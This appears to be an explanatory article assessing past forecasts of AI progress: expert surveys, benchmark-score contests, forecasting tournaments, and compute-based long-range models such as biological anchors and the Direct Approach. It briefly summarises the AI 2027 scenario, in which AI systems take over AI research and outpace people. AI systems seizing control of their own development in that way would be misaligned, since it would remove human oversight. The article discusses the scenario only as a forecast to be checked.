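| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | Perhaps done in 2026; journals have yet to judge |

The last entry is the hardest to settle. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. To meet the survey's definition, a system must routinely think of theorems as well as prove them. Even if mathematicians reject many of the papers, 2066 now looks much too late. The 2023 respondents' median of 22 years, or about 2045, was not much closer.

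Levermore set aside the answers from respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, because the earliest date was ten years after the first survey, in 2016. Those ten years have now passed, so these answers can be checked too. The median probabilities that AI Impacts published for that date add up to about 13 successes among the 32 tasks. The other respondents, who gave years for fixed probabilities, gave 28 of the tasks at least an even chance of success within the same ten years, which implies about 18 successes or more.

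The ten tasks Levermore counted, plus the school essay and the Putnam competition, make 12. A lenient judge could add translation and reading aloud, and might find others on careful review. The true number is therefore likely to be close to 13 or between the two forecasts. Deciding which group did better would take a task-by-task assessment like the one in 2023. Either way, the forecast total was again reasonably close despite very large errors on single tasks, especially in mathematics.

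### Answers that change with the wording

The gap between 13 and 18 arose even though AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two kinds of question. Asking for the probability of an event by a given date nearly always produces a later forecast than asking for the date by which it has a given probability. In 2016, the group asked for dates gave AI an even chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while the group asked for probabilities gave it a 27.5 per cent chance. In 2023, the forecast for machines that can do every task was 34 years away when people were asked for probabilities and 17 years away when they were asked for dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which kind of question gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

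The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger. In each round, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task more than 50 years before they could take over every occupation. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation. In 2016, the median estimate of the chance of this happening within 20 years was 10 per cent for all tasks and 0.01 per cent for all occupations. Respondents even expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could replace an AI researcher.

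Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference between answers about occupations and tasks. People asked about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may make them think harder about the obstacles. They may also have physical work in mind, or they may consider adoption by employers despite instructions to ignore it. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

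The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than eight years of AI progress did. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by 19 years. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual mistakes, but not an error that the question causes in everyone.

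### Milestones already behind them

Some respondents also seem not to have known what AI could already do. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that respondents in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. Levermore judged that AI could do this by February 2023, about half a year after the survey, and code-writing models were on sale even before the survey.

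The format may account for part of this error. AI Impacts keeps every task on the list, including any that its own staff think AI has achieved, and the curves it fits to the answers cannot place a task in the past. Respondents could still enter a very short time, but too few did. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, forecasts for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average shift was one year, about the same as the time between the rounds.

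An expert in one branch of AI may know little about recent work in another. Respondents receive tasks at random, so a specialist in computer vision may have to forecast when a machine will write novels. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly.

### Who answers

Response rates were 10 to 21 per cent, so the people who replied may differ from those who did not. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the people who replied could still hold different opinions from those who did not.

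Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates for the automation of work. In the 2016 survey by AI Impacts, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023, the gap between people educated in Asia and everyone else was 11 years.

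The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a fixed, hand-picked panel of AI experts, who disagree widely about hard problems. In 2025 it asked them how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

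AI Impacts probably surveys too few of the people who build the largest models, because their employers now publish less in the venues it samples from. Those people see new systems months before anyone else, and according to Portfolio, the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. They also have products to sell and money to raise. A survey that reached more of them would correct some outdated answers about present systems, but readers would have to allow for the respondents' financial interests when judging its long-range forecasts.

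## Forecasts of benchmark scores, checked against results

A forecast of a benchmark score names a number and a date, so it is easier to check than a forecast about the quality of an AI system's history essays, on which judges disagree. Several contests, some with prize money, have collected benchmark forecasts since 2021. The early forecasts of language models' scores were far too low. One large survey for 2025 was close on most of its benchmarks, but other forecasts made since then have again been too low.

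### The Steinhardt–Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years. Forecasters gave a probability for every range of scores, and the payment rule rewarded them for stating their real beliefs.

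The two best-known benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, without multiple-choice answers. Its creators tried it on computer science students, who got between 40 and 90 per cent right, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog on the future of AI. The best model in 2021 got 6.9 per cent. The third benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, tests whether a network still recognises images altered to fool it, and the fourth, Something Something v2, tests whether it recognises actions in short videos.

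| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

Scores on the two language benchmarks were far higher than forecasters had thought likely. They had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20 per cent on MATH by 2022. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and he was surprised by the forecasters' optimism when they predicted a score above 50 per cent for 2025. A model reached that level in 2022, three years early.

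Part of the miss on MMLU may be due to the website, which limited how wide a range people could enter. That limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could enter any range. The MATH score of June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

### What Minerva did

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best published score was still about 7 per cent, so the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. Because of the Minerva paper alone, the forecast was instead nearly 38 points too low.

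Minerva started from PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters that Google had already trained. The researchers did three things with it:

1. They trained it on another 26 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematics, and took care to keep the formulas, which the usual cleaning of web text often destroys. This added about 3 per cent to the original training.
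2. They put a few worked solutions in front of each problem, so that the model wrote out its steps before answering.
3. They had it solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer.

Google reported that PaLM scored 8.8 per cent on MATH. Minerva scored 33.6 per cent with a single answer to each problem, and 50.3 per cent with voting over multiple samples. Most of the gain therefore came from applying better data and more computation at answer time to an existing model. Prompting a model to write out its steps and voting over samples both became widely known only in early 2022, after the contest had closed to entries.

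"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and argued that substantial progress would need algorithmic improvements rather than just scale. This was correct, and the improvements took about a year and a half. A forecaster who accepted the argument could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. When a slow trend could change with a new method, the forecast needs a wide range and some probability of a jump. Scores had jumped on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's publication.

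On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent in March 2022, more than 7 points above Gopher, whose score of about 60 per cent was close to the forecast. This gap also came from a change of method, the Chinchilla correction, which means training a smaller model on more data with the same compute.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2023, with his reasons. They did well. The MATH result, 69.6 per cent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4 per cent, fell at the 66th. Community forecasts on the site Metaculus did about as well or slightly better.

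Hypermind's forecasters also had the MATH score within their range this time, and a narrower one than Steinhardt's. On MMLU they were too low again, and the result fell far outside their range, an error they could have avoided. In July 2022 their median for the next summer was 72.5 per cent, and Steinhardt pointed out that someone could reach 74.2 by combining two existing models, Minerva for the scientific subjects and Chinchilla for the rest.

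Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that the failure of 2022 did not happen because benchmarks are generally impossible to forecast a year ahead. Steinhardt thought that experts did better than he expected partly because they were now giving formal forecasts with something at stake, whereas the opinions he had in mind the year before came from hallway conversations.

### Two tournaments

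In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast alone and then tried to change one another's minds. Most of the 172 questions concern the longer term. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and four of those were about what AI systems could do. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

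| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' forecasts were clearly better than the superforecasters', though the results surprised the experts too. Some superforecasters seem to have started from old information. In the first round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55 per cent, when Minerva had already scored 50.3 per cent or was about to appear. They later raised their forecasts.

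Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and both groups expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the extended trend. The questions favoured these simple rules, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The tournament also asked about algorithmic efficiency, but that question belongs with the long-range forecasts.

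An older set of forecasts shows a different pattern. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports no bias towards fast or slow progress across all the questions together, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto warns against reading much into the overestimates. One of the computing questions, for example, was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training neural networks.

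The forecasts were also not very good. On Metaculus' logarithmic score, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament offered prize money, but its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Prieto cannot tell whether the questions were harder than usual or forecasters put less effort into them.

### An early case of too much optimism

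Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts for 2017 and graded them a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). Seven of the eleven he could settle came true, and the other four were overestimates. He had expected human-level speech recognition on most tests, a strong result on the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, an impressive advance in carrying skills from one task to another, and a top-three finish for a deep-learning program in a StarCraft tournament.

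He reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than chance. This includes one forecast that he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. Several forecasts gave only a level that a benchmark score would exceed, so they could turn out too high but not too low, which partly explains the direction of the errors.

His best forecasts came from extending a line on a graph. He did worst when he relied on a few optimistic experts, or on his impression that a subject was fashionable.

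### The survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and 421 people answered between 30 November and 20 January. Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
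| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting program given to the model scores 0, and a human expert's solution scores 1.

The changes were large, but only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. The FrontierMath score rose twentyfold, and the median forecast was off by less than a point. Respondents could also give an 80 per cent interval, and between 70 and 87 per cent of these intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. That is about the 80 per cent expected, although all the intervals for one benchmark are checked against the same result, so this amounts to five tests rather than hundreds.

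The starting scores complicate the comparison. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the reported FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 per cent. Epoch AI also lists a score of 71.7 per cent for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) excludes it because AI Digest understood that o3 had five attempts at each problem. For Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35 per cent, unaware that a government test had already given OpenAI's o1 a score of 45. With the correct figure, the forecast might have been 10 points higher, which would have halved the error.

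### Revenue

The same people were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58 per cent of their 80 per cent intervals contained it.

An outdated figure caused part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, which included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If the typical forecaster started from the survey's figure, he expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. On that assumption, the outdated figure and the underestimate of growth each account for about half of the error. Many respondents wrote that they had assumed revenue would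 double or triple, as in earlier years.

Other forecasts about the world outside benchmarks varied in accuracy. Respondents gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for biological and similar weapons, and 65 per cent for models that act on their own. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26. AI Digest had expected to leave the weapons question undecided because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April. Respondents also predicted that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

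These forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone, but they still greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on these questions than on benchmarks partly because they had less high-quality data to extrapolate.

### Forecasts for 2026

Not all forecasts have been as accurate as those in the 2025 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute has a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the institute asked them about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2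 reached 33 per cent shortly after the institute's survey closed.

The apparent five-year error rests on a very small test. A reader of that report noted that the set had 15 problems, that each of the leading models had solved just one, and that together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth nearly 7 points.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for software tasks, then uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On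 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was nearly all of the increase expected by the end of the year.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, made her own forecasts in mid-January. Her median forecast was that METR's measure at a 50 per cent success rate would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by December. A few weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

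Cotra also chose ten practical tasks, five that she thought 80 per cent likely to be within AI's reach by December and five that she thought 20 per cent likely. By August, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted two of the easier five as clearly done: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem of the year's mathematical olympiad. A third, making a simple story game from one paragraph of instructions, was probably within reach. Among the harder five, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal was arguably done in spirit, because AI systems had proved new theorems, though they might not have explained them well enough. No AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Two AI models did much of the checking for her.

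Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its numbers for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026, after more data had come in.

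The broadest comparison so far, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the results most, AI experts underestimated them by less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated them. Todd calls their overestimate small, but by his own rule of thumb, things they promised in six months took six to 18 months, and taking three times as long is a significant delay for anyone who had planned around the promise.

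### Where the errors came from

Many of the low forecasts ignored a visible trend in scores. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extrapolated the trend and wrote instead that the tasks looked hard. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because of the attention they would bring.

How hard a test looks to a person is a poor guide to how soon a model will pass it. Before the MATH contest, at least one researcher told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. Some people gave low forecasts for OSWorld because it seemed to require a good understanding of what is on a screen, but it later turned out that a program can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. Judging by apparent difficulty can also produce forecasts that are too high.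 The Epoch AI analyst had thought 75 per cent on FrontierMath a reasonable forecast for 2025 because about three-quarters of its problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, but models' successes and failures did not follow those levels.

Extrapolating from past scores does not help when the method changes. In 2021, extrapolating from earlier MATH scores would have given a forecast even lower than Hypermind's. At the end of 2024, reasoning training again raised scores faster than forecasters expected. The median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 appeared was below 24 per cent, a score o3 reached within weeks. Forecasts made afterwards were somewhat too high.

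Problems with the tests and the reported scores also distort the comparison. The 24 per cent for o3 was OpenAI's own figure, but the final result for the year came from Epoch AI. The highest score Epoch AI had measured was 18.7 per cent. OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and a tenth of its tasks depend on live websites. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks.

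The most serious case is SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 7 points too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were the reason, because earlier checks had found faults in 5 to 10 per cent of them. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of those audited, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly would then score around 84 per cent, unless it happened to pass some of the faulty tests. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' abilities correctly but predicted too high a score because they didn't account for the faulty tests.

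### Which questions, and which forecasters

Organisers of forecasting contests need questions that an outsider can settle, so they choose tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. These are also the easiest tasks for developers to train models on. Cotra says in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI systems. A record made up of such questions will show faster progress than one that included tasks that are hard to specify and grade, such as planning a wedding.

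In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI systems. He finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in this work than forecast, and that the gap is growing. He concedes that the forecasters had no such data at the time. Strictly speaking, his comparison does not count against a forecast of a benchmark score, which can be right even if the benchmark is a poor guide to office work.

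Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, so a forecast of 88 per cent can be at most 12 points too low but 88 points too high. When a test is new and scores are near zero, forecasts have nearly all their room for error on the low side. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Contests therefore tend to use new tests, which alone makes large underestimates more common than large overestimates. Models did worse than forecast on one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, adversarial images, which has also received the least attention of the four since.

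The forecasters also differed between contests. Half of the respondents to the 2025 survey expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 73 per cent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. The superforecasters of 2022 had earned that title mostly by answering geopolitical questions. The two results do not show that forecasters improved between 2022 and 2025, because different people answered different questions, and the later group had three more years of fast progress to look back on. A fairer test would follow the same people over several years, as the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do.

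In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. The 2022 tournament likewise showed no relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and the risks they saw by 2100.

### Right number, different cause

Brundage forecast that by the end of 2017 the best median score on a set of Atari games would be between 300 and 500 per cent of a human tester's. Ape-X reached 434 per cent, using far more computing power and far more hours of play than its predecessors. Among systems with resources similar to those of 2016, the best he knew of scored 223 per cent. His forecast of the record was correct, but it would have been too high as a forecast of progress from better methods alone. Brundage acknowledged this after an Atari specialist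 pointed it out.

Steinhardt's MATH forecast for 2023 is a milder example. He had listed the improvements he expected and roughly how many points each would add, and most of them happened. But he forgot that larger models also train on more data, and he did not consider that the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva. OpenAI's version of GPT-4 trained on about 1.5 billion tokens of it, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The model probably gained several points from training on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which OpenAI had done only to make the format uniform. A better way of choosing among many answers, which Steinhardt had also expected, added about 10 points in OpenAI's paper, but the method's training data broke the contest's rules. Some of these errors made his forecast too high and others too low, and the actual score was near the middle of his range.

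The median FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was even closer, but it combined forecasts that were far too low, from people who had not seen o3, with forecasts that were too high, from people who had.

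## Long-range forecasts that assume a rate of improvement

A forecast for next year can extrapolate test scores. But no score marks the point at which an AI system would transform the economy, so long-range forecasters usually extrapolate computing power instead. They guess how much compute it would take to train such a system and estimate when a developer could afford it. Better methods reduce the compute needed, so these forecasters have to assume a rate of algorithmic progress.

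The calculation has three parts:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train the system with the methods of a chosen starting year.
2. Lower that requirement each year by the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.
3. Project how many FLOP the largest training run could use each year, from the growth of spending and the falling price of computation.

The forecast date is the year in which the budget reaches the requirement. Suppose the requirement starts at a trillion times the largest training run so far, and the compute in that run grows by a factor of 2.8 a year:

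| Halving time of the requirement | Fall in the requirement over ten years | Years until the budget is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | none | 27 |
| 30 months | 16 times | 21 |
| 16 months | 180 times | 18 |
| 8 months | 33,000 times | 13 |
| 3 months | 1 trillion times | 7 |

The last three halving times match the estimates from Hernandez and Brown, from the 2024 study of language models, and from Scher's median line. The first, 30 months, is roughly the halving time assumed in the best-known long-range model.

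The dates differ less than the ten-year factors because growing budgets close much of the gap whatever the rate of improvement. The rate matters more when budgets grow slowly. If compute grew by only 40 per cent a year, a halving time of 30 months would put the date 45 years away, and a halving time of 8 months would put it 20 years away.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She answered in six ways and gave each a weight, as Epoch AI explains in a summary of her report:

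| Anchor | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes as fast as a brain and gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
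| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. A system learning to run a company may have to wait months for a result, so each lesson takes far more computation than it does for a system learning to predict the next word.

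Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and lengthened that period to between two and three years. She reasoned that image recognition has clear benchmarks that many researchers work on directly, while nobody can work directly on the cost of training a transformative model before one exists. She added that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this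 input than on the other three main inputs to her forecast, and that many readers would want to change it.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the site Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's inputs with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's estimates. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she left out the growing length of training runs. She put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 per cent, or a tripling each year. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while her inputs implied a factor of 3.6. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later model of the same type, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

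By the figures in the first table, lengthening the halving time from 16 to 30 months adds about three years to the forecast, and using image recognition as the guide to language models adds about five more. Cotra's cautious adjustment therefore contributed less to the error than her use of image recognition, though little other evidence was available in 2020.

The essay calls her conclusion about twenty years too late, but it is comparing it with what forecasters now expect, since no transformative AI has arrived. Only the inputs can be scored so far, and even the factor of 3 is an estimate with a wide interval.

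Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the price of computation. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and given more weight to early dates. The model's probability of transformative AI by the current median forecast date was less than 10 per cent. Another critic, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a change of paradigm that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. That change has not happened. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so transformative AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought.

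In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at 15 per cent. She had since decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, that a system able to do this might learn from quick feedback alone, and that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. A new measurement of algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons for the change.

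### The tournament's answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included questions on three of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers with her estimates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

On algorithmic progress, the tournament asked how much more efficiently than AlexNet a network would reach AlexNet's accuracy by the end of 2024 and of 2030. Extending the old trend gives a gain of 382 times by 2024 and 9,768 times by 2030. The superforecasters' median implied faster progress than Cotra had assumed, but some doubted that anyone would keep trying to improve the record. OpenAI had set up a public page for new records and had received none, and researchers were by then more interested in very large models. The answer therefore depended on interest in an old benchmark as much as on progress in methods, so the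 question is a poor test of any rate meant for language models.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about hardware and budgets, and this affected the result more. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Five of the eight members of one team had started from outdated chip prices. One team's median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $25 million, although Epoch AI later estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $61 million.

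With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 per cent. They evidently either rejected her estimates of the compute required or doubted that this much compute would be enough, so their direct answer can hardly be read as a forecast of algorithmic progress.

### The Direct Approach

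The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, uses the scaling law instead of the brain to estimate how much training compute would make a model's scientific writing indistinguishable from a human expert's. The lower a model's removable loss, the more text a judge needs to read to tell the two apart. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a transformative model would have to fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. They also guessed that people need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge would. In the middle of the range, about 21,000 tokens, the perfect judge would need 400. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to bring the loss low enough.

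The model treats nearly every input as a range, which addresses Hobbhahn's objection. For algorithmic progress, it takes the rate from computer vision, about a factor of 2.5 a year, and multiplies it by a guess at how well that rate transfers to transformative models. The published simulation's settings give a typical factor of 2.3 a year. The simulation also limits the total gain, with a median limit of about 160,000 times the efficiency of 2023, because a steady rate without a limit would eventually reduce the computation needed to train a transformative model to almost nothing.

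The forecast gave a 57 per cent chance of a transformative model by 2030 and an 85 per cent chance by 2050, with a median of 2029. An earlier set of inputs had given a median of 2036. Between the two versions, Epoch AI raised its rates of algorithmic progress and of growth in spending, among other changes. The median therefore moved seven years earlier without any new evidence about what a transformative model would need.

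The requirement is at least as uncertain as the rates. The model uses the original Chinchilla exponents, which Besiroglu, who helped develop the Direct Approach, later found to be wrong. Cutting the removable loss tenfold takes about 3 million times as much compute with those exponents, and about 400,000 times as much with the corrected ones. The model's median date is still three years away. Epoch AI presents the results as what careful extrapolation implies, and says they are not its staff's overall view.

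### Orders of magnitude and "unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) on comparisons between models rather than on a compute requirement. He described GPT-2 as writing like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a clever school-leaver, and asked when developers would have made another advance of that size. He assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of 3) a year. He expected effective compute to grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, with a best guess of 100,000-fold.

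He also expected gains from what he called unhobbling, which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. His examples included letting a model reason step by step, use tools and work on a problem for much longer. He thought all these gains together made AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.

Aschenbrenner's combined rate of about 10x a year is almost the same as the 10.7x in Crox's comparison, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on Epoch AI's estimates. At 10.7x a year, the gain over four years would be about 13,000x, which is inside his range but well below his best guess. His clearest success was his forecast about unhobbling. OpenAI released o1 three months after he published it, and reasoning training soon brought large gains. But he gave no yearly rate for unhobbling, so a forecaster cannot tell whether it is on schedule. The date he gave for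 AGI is more than a year away.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* gives dates for particular methods. In its account, AI assistants make algorithmic progress at the leading American company 50% faster in early 2026. In January 2027 the company has a model that never stops training, a form of continual learning. Two more breakthroughs follow in March. One lets the model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. The other is a repeated cycle in which many copies of a model work on a problem at length, and the company then trains the next model to produce the result directly. By September, AI researchers make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

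The forecast breakthroughs are not due until next year. Reasoning in vectors has had modest results so far, and BDH-CQ is limited to coloured-grid puzzles. The repeated cycle is closer to current practice, because developers already train models on the best results of the models' own long attempts.

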